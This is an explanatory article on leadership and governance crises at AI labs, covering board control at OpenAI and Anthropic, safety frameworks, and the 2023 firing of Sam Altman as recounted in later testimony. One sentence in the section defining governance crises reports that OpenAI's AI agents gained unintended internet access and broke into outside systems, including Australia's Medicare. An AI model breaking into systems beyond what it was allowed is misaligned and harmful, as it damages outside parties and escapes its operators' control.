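# Leadership and internal culture at AI labs during governance crises

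## How AI labs are governed and what a governance crisis is

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known in the West are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI. Leaders of these companies have warned that their own technology could do enormous harm, and the companies themselves still hold much of the control over that risk. So it matters who in a lab can stop a release, who can dismiss the person who makes that decision, and how everyone behaves when they disagree about it. Since November 2023, several of these disagreements have become public. Directors, executives and staff have often given conflicting accounts of the same events in memos, court testimony, leaks and resignation letters.

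### From the board to the release decision

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect directors, the directors hire the chief executive, and the chief executive or a subordinate decides when a product is ready. Boards rarely vote on a product. Their main power is the ability to replace the chief executive, which gives them only imprecise control over individual releases. A board that dislikes a release can ask questions, apply pressure, or fire someone.

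Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own. What those duties serve depends on the lab's legal form. A charity's directors serve its charitable purpose, while a conventional business corporation's directors serve the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two, as a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic states in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, that its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

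Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) wide latitude in balancing profit against public benefit, so long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce this balancing duty, and stockholders can do so only if they hold a minimum stake. PBC status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

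### Who can overrule whom at four labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Most directors could hold no financial stake in the business. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. No investor could outvote the board, not even Microsoft, which had invested billions. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors together forced the board to reinstate him five days later, although nobody had the formal power to overrule it.

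OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the form the company has had since 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. These powers come from special voting rights, since the Foundation held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for investors and current and former staff. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original plan to free the business from nonprofit control, concluded that the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. But the campaign also found that, although only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, it shares the right to remove them, so somebody else, presumably the stockholders, could remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep.

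The overlap between the two boards weakens the arrangement more. At the start, Altman and all but one of the other Foundation directors also sat on the Group's board, so when the Foundation supervises the Group, its directors are mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation seems to have kept that promise in 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend. He votes on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the Group's. But the Foundation also put two business leaders, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both boards.

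Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority.

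A group entitled to appoint most of a board can still lack a majority of votes if one of its seats is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, counted seven board seats that October. The trust could fill four, but one of those was vacant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two, and a director chosen by investors held the last. The chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three.

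Anthropic's rules changed again when it went public. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, with trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single new Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public investors can never hold more than 49.9% of that vote, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree on a question, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

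Whether anyone can overrule the trust is harder to establish. In early October, loops found no clause in the company's charter that would let other stockholders do it, but noted that the trust's governing agreement is not public. Three weeks later, after going through the share-sale filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If he is right, the trust is ordinarily a strong check but would be weak against founders and staff acting together, an alliance similar to the one that beat OpenAI's board in 2023.

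Anthropic argues that the arrangement shields its mission from investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters also found that, because the trust controls the board, Anthropic qualifies for an exemption in Nasdaq's rules, which it uses to seat Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. Anthropic declined to comment.

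Google DeepMind's leaders can argue with their parent company, but they have no trust or nonprofit to appeal to. Google bought the original London lab in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023. The lab's head reports to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent, who reports to a board that Alphabet's stockholders elect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the stockholder votes between them.

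At xAI, nobody inside the lab has the formal power to overrule Elon Musk. He founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by 2024. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. Disagreements there are likely to end in resignations more often than in votes, which also makes them harder for outsiders to see.

### Safety frameworks and review bodies

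Most labs have a safety framework and a group of people to check the chief executive's decisions about releases. The framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has called its version a "preparedness framework", Anthropic a "responsible scaling policy" and Google DeepMind a "frontier safety framework".

The core of a lab's safety framework is an if-then rule. For example, a lab might test whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model's score passes a set threshold, then the lab's protections (security against theft of the model, filters on its answers) must reach a set standard. If the lab cannot reach that standard, it should pause development or deployment until it can. A full framework also covers how the lab looks for risks that nobody has listed yet, how much risk it will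 accept, and who makes and checks these decisions.

Few labs had written all of this down by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was by choice.

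The findings on authority matter most for a governance crisis. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Frameworks this vague do little to settle a dispute over a release, because each side can interpret them its own way. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a dedicated risk executive.

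The frameworks have some legal force. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

An internal safety review body examines the evidence and either advises on a release or rules on it. Its members may be staff who report to the chief executive or directors who can overrule him. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors with that power. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the Group's board. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House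 official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the trust, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A review timed to the public release can also come too late, because labs first use their newest models themselves, often to speed up their own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "internal deployment" and reports that governance of it appeared to be absent. The paper proposes that each lab create a technical team to monitor how staff use such models and a board to supervise decisions about that use. SB-53 now requires frameworks to cover internal deployment, which addresses part of the concern.

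### The terms

All of these arrangements are forms of *self-governance*, in which a lab controls its own risks through its board, committees, policies and staff, without outside enforcement. The line between self-governance and regulation is blurring as laws begin to refer to the labs' frameworks, but the labs still write those frameworks.

A *stated norm* is what an organisation says its people do, and a *practised norm* is what they actually do and are rewarded for. For example, a lab may state that any employee can delay a launch over a safety concern, but if the last person who tried lost a promotion, the team knows that the practised norm is different. Stelling and colleagues could score only stated norms, and they warn that written commitments may not match practice. Evidence about practised norms comes largely from *insider accounts*, which are descriptions of a lab by people who worked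 there or sat on its board. These accounts may be sworn, published, leaked or anonymous.

A *governance crisis* is an open dispute inside a lab over who holds authority, whether they used it properly, or whether the lab is keeping its stated commitments. An event can damage a lab without causing such a dispute. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images. This was an embarrassing product failure but not a governance crisis, because Google's leaders called it a mistake and nobody openly contested their right to fix it.

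In November 2023, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The staff were disputing whether the directors had used their authority properly and should keep it, so the letter fits the definition of a governance crisis even though no product had failed and no customer had been harmed.

Some cases are borderline. In mid-2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) gained unintended internet access and broke into outside systems, including Australia's Medicare. By itself, this is a security failure, though it is far more harmful than most boardroom disputes. It would become a governance crisis if people inside the company said openly that leaders had skipped a safeguard they had promised or kept information from the safety committee.

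The table lists the main disputes in order. The last entry is a settlement of who holds power at Anthropic. It involved no open dispute, but is included because it sets the rules for the next dispute.

| Date | Lab | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board removes Altman, saying he was not consistently candid; he returns after five days, and a later review finds that his conduct "did not mandate removal" |
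| May 2024 | OpenAI | Leaders of a safety team resign, and one says products have come before safety; Altman replies that the company has more to do and will do it |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Exit contracts come to light that threatened the equity of departing staff who would not promise silence; Altman says he had not known of the term |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Nearly 200 staff ask leaders to end military contracts; Google says its work follows its AI principles |
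| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Current and former staff publish a letter asking for protection when they warn of risks |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | OpenAI | The company proposes to end nonprofit control, citing its need for capital; former staff object, and the nonprofit keeps control |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The company rewrites its safety framework, and critics say it has dropped a central promise; Anthropic answers that pausing alone would help nobody |
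| April to May 2026 | OpenAI | Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring goes to trial, and the jury finds that he sued too late |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The company goes public with 50.1% of general votes in its founders' hands and a majority of board seats in the trust's gift |

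## The firing of Sam Altman and honesty toward the board

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The only reason they gave publicly was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). They did not write that he had lied, though some of them thought he had. Altman has had to answer both charges ever since, most recently before a jury in May 2026, and evidence for one does not always support the other.

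### Candour, lying, discretion and tact

*Candour* means telling an overseer, unprompted, what it needs to know to do its job. This is a higher standard than not lying. A chief executive can answer every question truthfully and still leave the board ignorant, because directors cannot ask about a product they have never heard of. Lying also requires an intent to mislead, whereas an executive can fail to be candid through carelessness or a habit of treating the board as an afterthought.

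Discretion means keeping information from people who don't need it, such as rivals, reporters and most of the staff. A chief executive can do this and still be candid with the board. He can also leave out trivial details, because directors who received every bug report would miss the reports that mattered. OpenAI's board acted mainly by keeping or replacing the chief executive, so it needed to know about the largest risks and releases, and about anything relevant to that decision.

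Tact can be hard to distinguish from dishonesty. A manager who tells two rivals that he respects both of their plans is being tactful, but if he tells each of them that the company will follow their plan over the other's, he has misled at least one. Much of the testimony about Altman concerns conversations like this, mostly with executives rather than directors. These conversations still matter to the board because directors learn about the company partly from those executives, and will hear conflicting accounts if the executives were told different things.

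Two witnesses at the 2026 trial explained why a nonprofit board depends on its executives' honesty, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, said that its structure required the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Elon Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness at $1,500 an hour, said that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers instead of managing the organisation itself, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important duties. To evaluate the chief executive, though, directors rely heavily on information that he controls.

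### Sutskever's memo

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and six remained. Three of the six were company executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not proposed it because he thought it could not succeed while most directors were on friendly terms with Altman, as they had been before the departures.

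Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, when lawyers for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft questioned him for Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he first raised his concerns in conversation with the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He believed the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

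Most of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She supplied most or all of the screenshots, including her own written review of Altman and, Sutskever thought, a text exchange between Altman and Brockman. She was also his only source for several of the stories. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

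OpenAI's lawyer went through the names in the memo and asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to each person. He had not spoken to most of them. It "didn't occur to me", he said, adding that he had fully believed what Murati told him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had.

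Sutskever did have some first-hand knowledge. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he counted this as lying. An outsider would need to know exactly what Altman told each man to judge this, since vague encouragement to both would be closer to tact. Sutskever also complained in the memo that Altman was indecisive. Before Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, he had reportedly wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever admitted that he did not know precisely what the conditions were. If the story is accurate, Altman was avoiding a conflict, which can do a lot of damage without being dishonest.

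Published accounts differ on the length of Sutskever's memo on Altman. Sutskever accepted the figure of 52 pages in his deposition, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) repeats it. *The New Yorker*, which obtained the memos for an investigation published in April 2026, described about 70 pages. The likeliest explanation is that the magazine also counted a separate memo criticising Brockman, which Sutskever sent to the board as well. The two together could plausibly fill 70 pages. This is an inference, because the deposition did not cover the length of the Brockman memo, and Musk's lawyers complained that day that they had never received it.

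Accounts also differ on how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year, while Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that he had spent months. In the deposition, Sutskever said only that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and he rejected the word "planning". He collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The three accounts would fit together reasonably well if he had doubts for a year and then gathered evidence over a shorter period.

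### Five days in November

Another dispute before the firing concerned a paper Toner co-published in October 2023, which cast Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's later claim that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. According to Sutskever's deposition, he also disliked the paper and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had an arguable reason to want Toner gone, but her complaint is about what he told other people to bring that about.

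At about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. He had learned of it only minutes earlier. The directors also made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they said he would keep his job. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned within hours. Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting. He said in 2025 that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

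By Saturday the directors were discussing whether to bring Altman back. In a memo that day, management told staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance", which made the board's wording harder to interpret. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". In a meeting with the board, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

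Sutskever and Toner still disagree about OpenAI's contact with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that either Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her, with a proposal that the two companies merge and Anthropic's leaders take over. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said Toner was the most supportive director. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that he said Anthropic had raised. Toner says his version is untrue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, believes her and reports her view that the brief contact was unrelated to the other events. If so, it doesn't help explain why the directors fired Altman.

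On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had promoted two days before, was by then working to rehire them. The talks failed, and late that day the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. During these days Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange later became a joke online.

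Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman on Monday, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions. At the trial he said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but he and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. In a message OpenAI published soon afterwards, Altman wrote that he felt "zero ill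 will" toward Sutskever.

During those five days the directors never explained in public what Altman had failed to tell them. Mowshowitz thinks they lost the fight because of this silence and because Sutskever and Murati refused to tell the staff what had upset them. This is plausible, though nobody can know how employees who wanted Altman back would have reacted to a list of grievances.

### What the insiders said afterwards

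Toner gave her fullest early account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases lied outright to the board. She said the directors had taken so long to act because Altman had a harmless-sounding explanation each time they raised something, and it took years of this for all four to conclude that they could not believe him. She rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had alarmed the board.

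She said much the same under oath, in video testimony that jurors watched in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien report that she said there was "no one single cause" and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She traced the decision to when Sutskever confided in her. McCauley, also on video, spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She said they were hearing of a toxic culture in which other people copied his dishonesty. The headline of Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, quotes her full phrase.

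Murati's testimony was the most mixed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was sometimes deceptive with her, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. After the firing, she pressed the directors to justify it more fully because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

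This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, reported by Reuters, that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Perhaps Murati wanted the board to rein Altman in and did not expect it to fire him, or perhaps she changed her mind once she saw the company falling apart. She was the main source for the case against him, yet she opposed his firing. The directors do not seem to have known how she would react when they made her interim chief executive.

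Press reports disagree about whom Murati meant in her best-known phrase, which described someone "creating chaos" among the executives. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) identifies the person as Musk, while the Khaleej Times report identifies him as Altman. Altman is more likely, since Murati had been on OpenAI's leadership team for five years by November 2023 and Musk had left the board in 2018.

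A fourth witness, Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally on "a couple of" occasions. She has close ties to Musk, who is suing Altman. She now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

Journalists have gathered the widest set of accounts. For their *New Yorker* investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal documents, including Sutskever's memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had also compiled memos, and quotes the magazine's description of the material as a whole as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

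Farrow and Marantz discussed their findings in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They had looked for a single hidden act that would explain the firing and concluded there was none. Instead they found many small episodes, some trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman had apparently claimed to have been a champion ping-pong player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. Other sources alleged that he had concealed some of his financial interests, or had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Farrow said a majority of the people they spoke to had found they could not rely on what Altman told them.

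This is more evidence than the directors had in 2023, and it suggests that others shared their complaint. But its strength depends on the individual episodes, which are small, and the reporters heard about many of them from people who had already fallen out with Altman. Outsiders can most closely examine the ChatGPT launch and the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast. Daily Journal reports that she repeated this in her testimony and said she was used to the board not being informed. According to the Khaleej Times, Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". If that is right, directors objected before anybody was looking for grounds to fire Altman.

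The best excuse for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its launch is that hardly anybody at OpenAI knew the launch was important. The company called ChatGPT a free "research preview", built it on a model from a series that developers could already use, and was surprised by its popularity. Asking directors to approve every preview would waste their time.

But the company could have told the directors about the launch in one email, without asking them to vote on it. The charity they governed existed to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, and the company was about to release a chatbot to the general public. Almost any definition of "what the board needs to know" would seem to include this. The case for telling them grew stronger once large numbers of people were using ChatGPT, because the directors were then responsible for a product they knew no more about than anyone else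 online.

On this evidence, Altman was not candid with the board about the launch, but he did not lie about it, since neither Toner nor Zilis described him making a false statement. The board was partly responsible, because it could have adopted a rule requiring notice of releases, and these directors kept Altman in his post for almost another year.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

Shortly before his dismissal, Altman presented GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, at a developer conference. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to review new models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass this board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

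The episode appears to be the one that Sutskever covered in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever could have checked the alleged lie with Jason Kwon, another senior executive, who knew what he thought and what he had told Altman, but he did not ask him. At the deposition, Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He added that he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the matter, but that he had learned how much first-hand knowledge counts, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

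Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than either witness. He contended that Altman had released the model with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. In answer to a hypothetical question, Schizer told the jury that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He did not know whether Molo's claims were true.

Murati swore that Altman misreported the lawyers' view to her. She is a first-hand witness to what he said, but not to what the lawyers had told him. If he had misunderstood them, his statement was false but not a lie. The testimony gives much less support to the stronger charge that the model reached the public without a review it should have had.

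Reports also confuse this episode with another. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* names a deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing. The India deployment involved a different model, and proof that one episode happened would not establish that the other did.

Even if Murati is right, Altman's alleged lie was to a subordinate, so it bears only indirectly on his candour toward the board. Murati ran the company's research, product and safety functions, and false information about a safety requirement would have weakened a check the directors depended on. Toner made a more direct charge in her 2024 interview, saying that Altman had given the board itself inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If he did so knowingly, he was neither candid nor truthful. Even if he had simply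 lost track of the processes, he would have failed at candour, though not truthfulness, and the directors would still have been overseeing safety with bad information.

### Altman's defence and the board's haste

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo began the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar, but did not accept the description. According to Wang, he called himself honest and trustworthy, said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and attributed part of the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings". He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

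This denial of lying only partly answers the charge that the directors made in 2023, because someone can leave a board uninformed without trying to deceive it. Still, intent matters a great deal to whether Altman deserved to lose his job without warning. If a chief executive is careless, directors can often correct the problem by telling him exactly what they expect to hear and when. That is much harder if he lies to them.

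Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman after the deposition became public, writing that history would show him to be "no more flawed than anyone". Achiam had recently criticised some of the company's legal tactics, so he was not defending it on everything. Mowshowitz, who quotes Achiam, disagrees. He thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of his peers, but is a better head of OpenAI than a generic replacement would be. Farrow came away thinking Altman was less Machiavellian than his harshest critics believe. Altman told him he was a people pleaser, acknowledged having had some problems of this kind, and said he had changed over time.

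The most damaging criticism of the board comes from Sutskever, one of its own members. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the process leading up to the removal had been correct, he said it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Looking back at the memo, he still thought he had meant it as a case for termination. At the trial he compared the attempt to a "Hail Mary", a long, desperate pass by a losing team at the end of an American football game.

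The directors had a reason for secrecy. If they believed that Altman could talk his way out of anything and turn colleagues against each other, advance notice would have given him time to do so, as Sutskever feared. But secrecy also meant that Altman could not correct any mistakes in a memo that relied heavily on one source. The directors could have reduced this problem without giving him much notice by hiring outside counsel, taking a signed statement from Murati, and asking Kwon about the safety review on the day they confronted Altman. They would then have had firmer evidence to show the staff, and they would have learned earlier that their main source did not want him gone.

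### The WilmerHale review

The new board kept its promise of an investigation. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings.

Some of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' announcement had "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It found that they fired Altman because they lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. This agrees with Toner's account and makes a secret motive unlikely.

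Other findings in the summary favour Altman. His conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the summary's most quoted phrase. The summary also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is narrower than it sounds. Conduct mandates removal only if no reasonable board could keep the person, and a great deal of behaviour that falls short of that bar would still justify a dismissal. The finding that the announcement was accurate is also narrow. It means that the directors gave their real reasons, but leaves open whether those reasons were well founded. The committee did not state in its summary whether Altman had lied to the board,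 which was the question the investigation most needed to answer, or list the occasions on which he had failed to inform it.

The full record might answer the question of Altman's honesty toward the board, but OpenAI never released a written report. *The New Yorker* found that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that the directors who joined after the firing had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. Oral briefings leave no document for a later court, regulator or director to read. Companies often have legitimate reasons to keep such reports private, including legal privilege and the confidentiality of witnesses, but OpenAI could have published a fuller account without naming anyone.

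Taylor and Summers, who were judging Altman, had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, and a finding that he should have stayed fired would have undone that deal. Musk's lawyers argued that Nadella had helped choose the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. These circumstances do not prove bias, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, although he felt too removed from the process to assess the investigation itself. On the day it announced the results, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

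### The 2026 verdict

Most of these people gave sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, and for three weeks the case seemed to put Altman's character on trial for the first time. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

The jurors did not have to choose, because on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

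The verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest with his board. Even a ruling on the merits would probably have left that question open, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Those claims depended on what Altman and Brockman promised Musk when they founded OpenAI and whether they broke that promise when they restructured it, not on what Altman was obliged to tell Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever in 2023 or whether he told them.

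## Staff who back or oppose their leaders

OpenAI's employees had no vote on whether Sam Altman should run the company, but they did as much as anyone to put him back in charge. Their support doesn't necessarily show that he has good character, even though they had worked with him and outsiders had not, because employees can side with a leader for reasons that have little to do with his conduct. Several of the people who wanted Altman back have since explained their reasons under oath.

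### The letter of November 2023

Staff published their letter on 20 November 2023, three days after the firing. The signers wrote that they might resign and follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft, and that they would do so soon unless every director resigned and the two men returned.

Signature counts vary, probably because names kept arriving. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) gives 91% of 770 employees, or about 700 people. Press counts that Monday reached 738, or 96%, and the figure of 745 is about 97%. The board gave way the next day, before anyone had to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many signers would have left.

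### Why they signed

Trust in Altman is the simplest explanation, and it may be the right one for many signers. ChatGPT had succeeded under his leadership, and the directors had given the staff no specific reason to doubt him. But some people who doubted him also wanted him back. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that they included Murati, the main source for the case against him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had understood his return to be the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting a Business Insider report, gives this as her only reason for supporting him.

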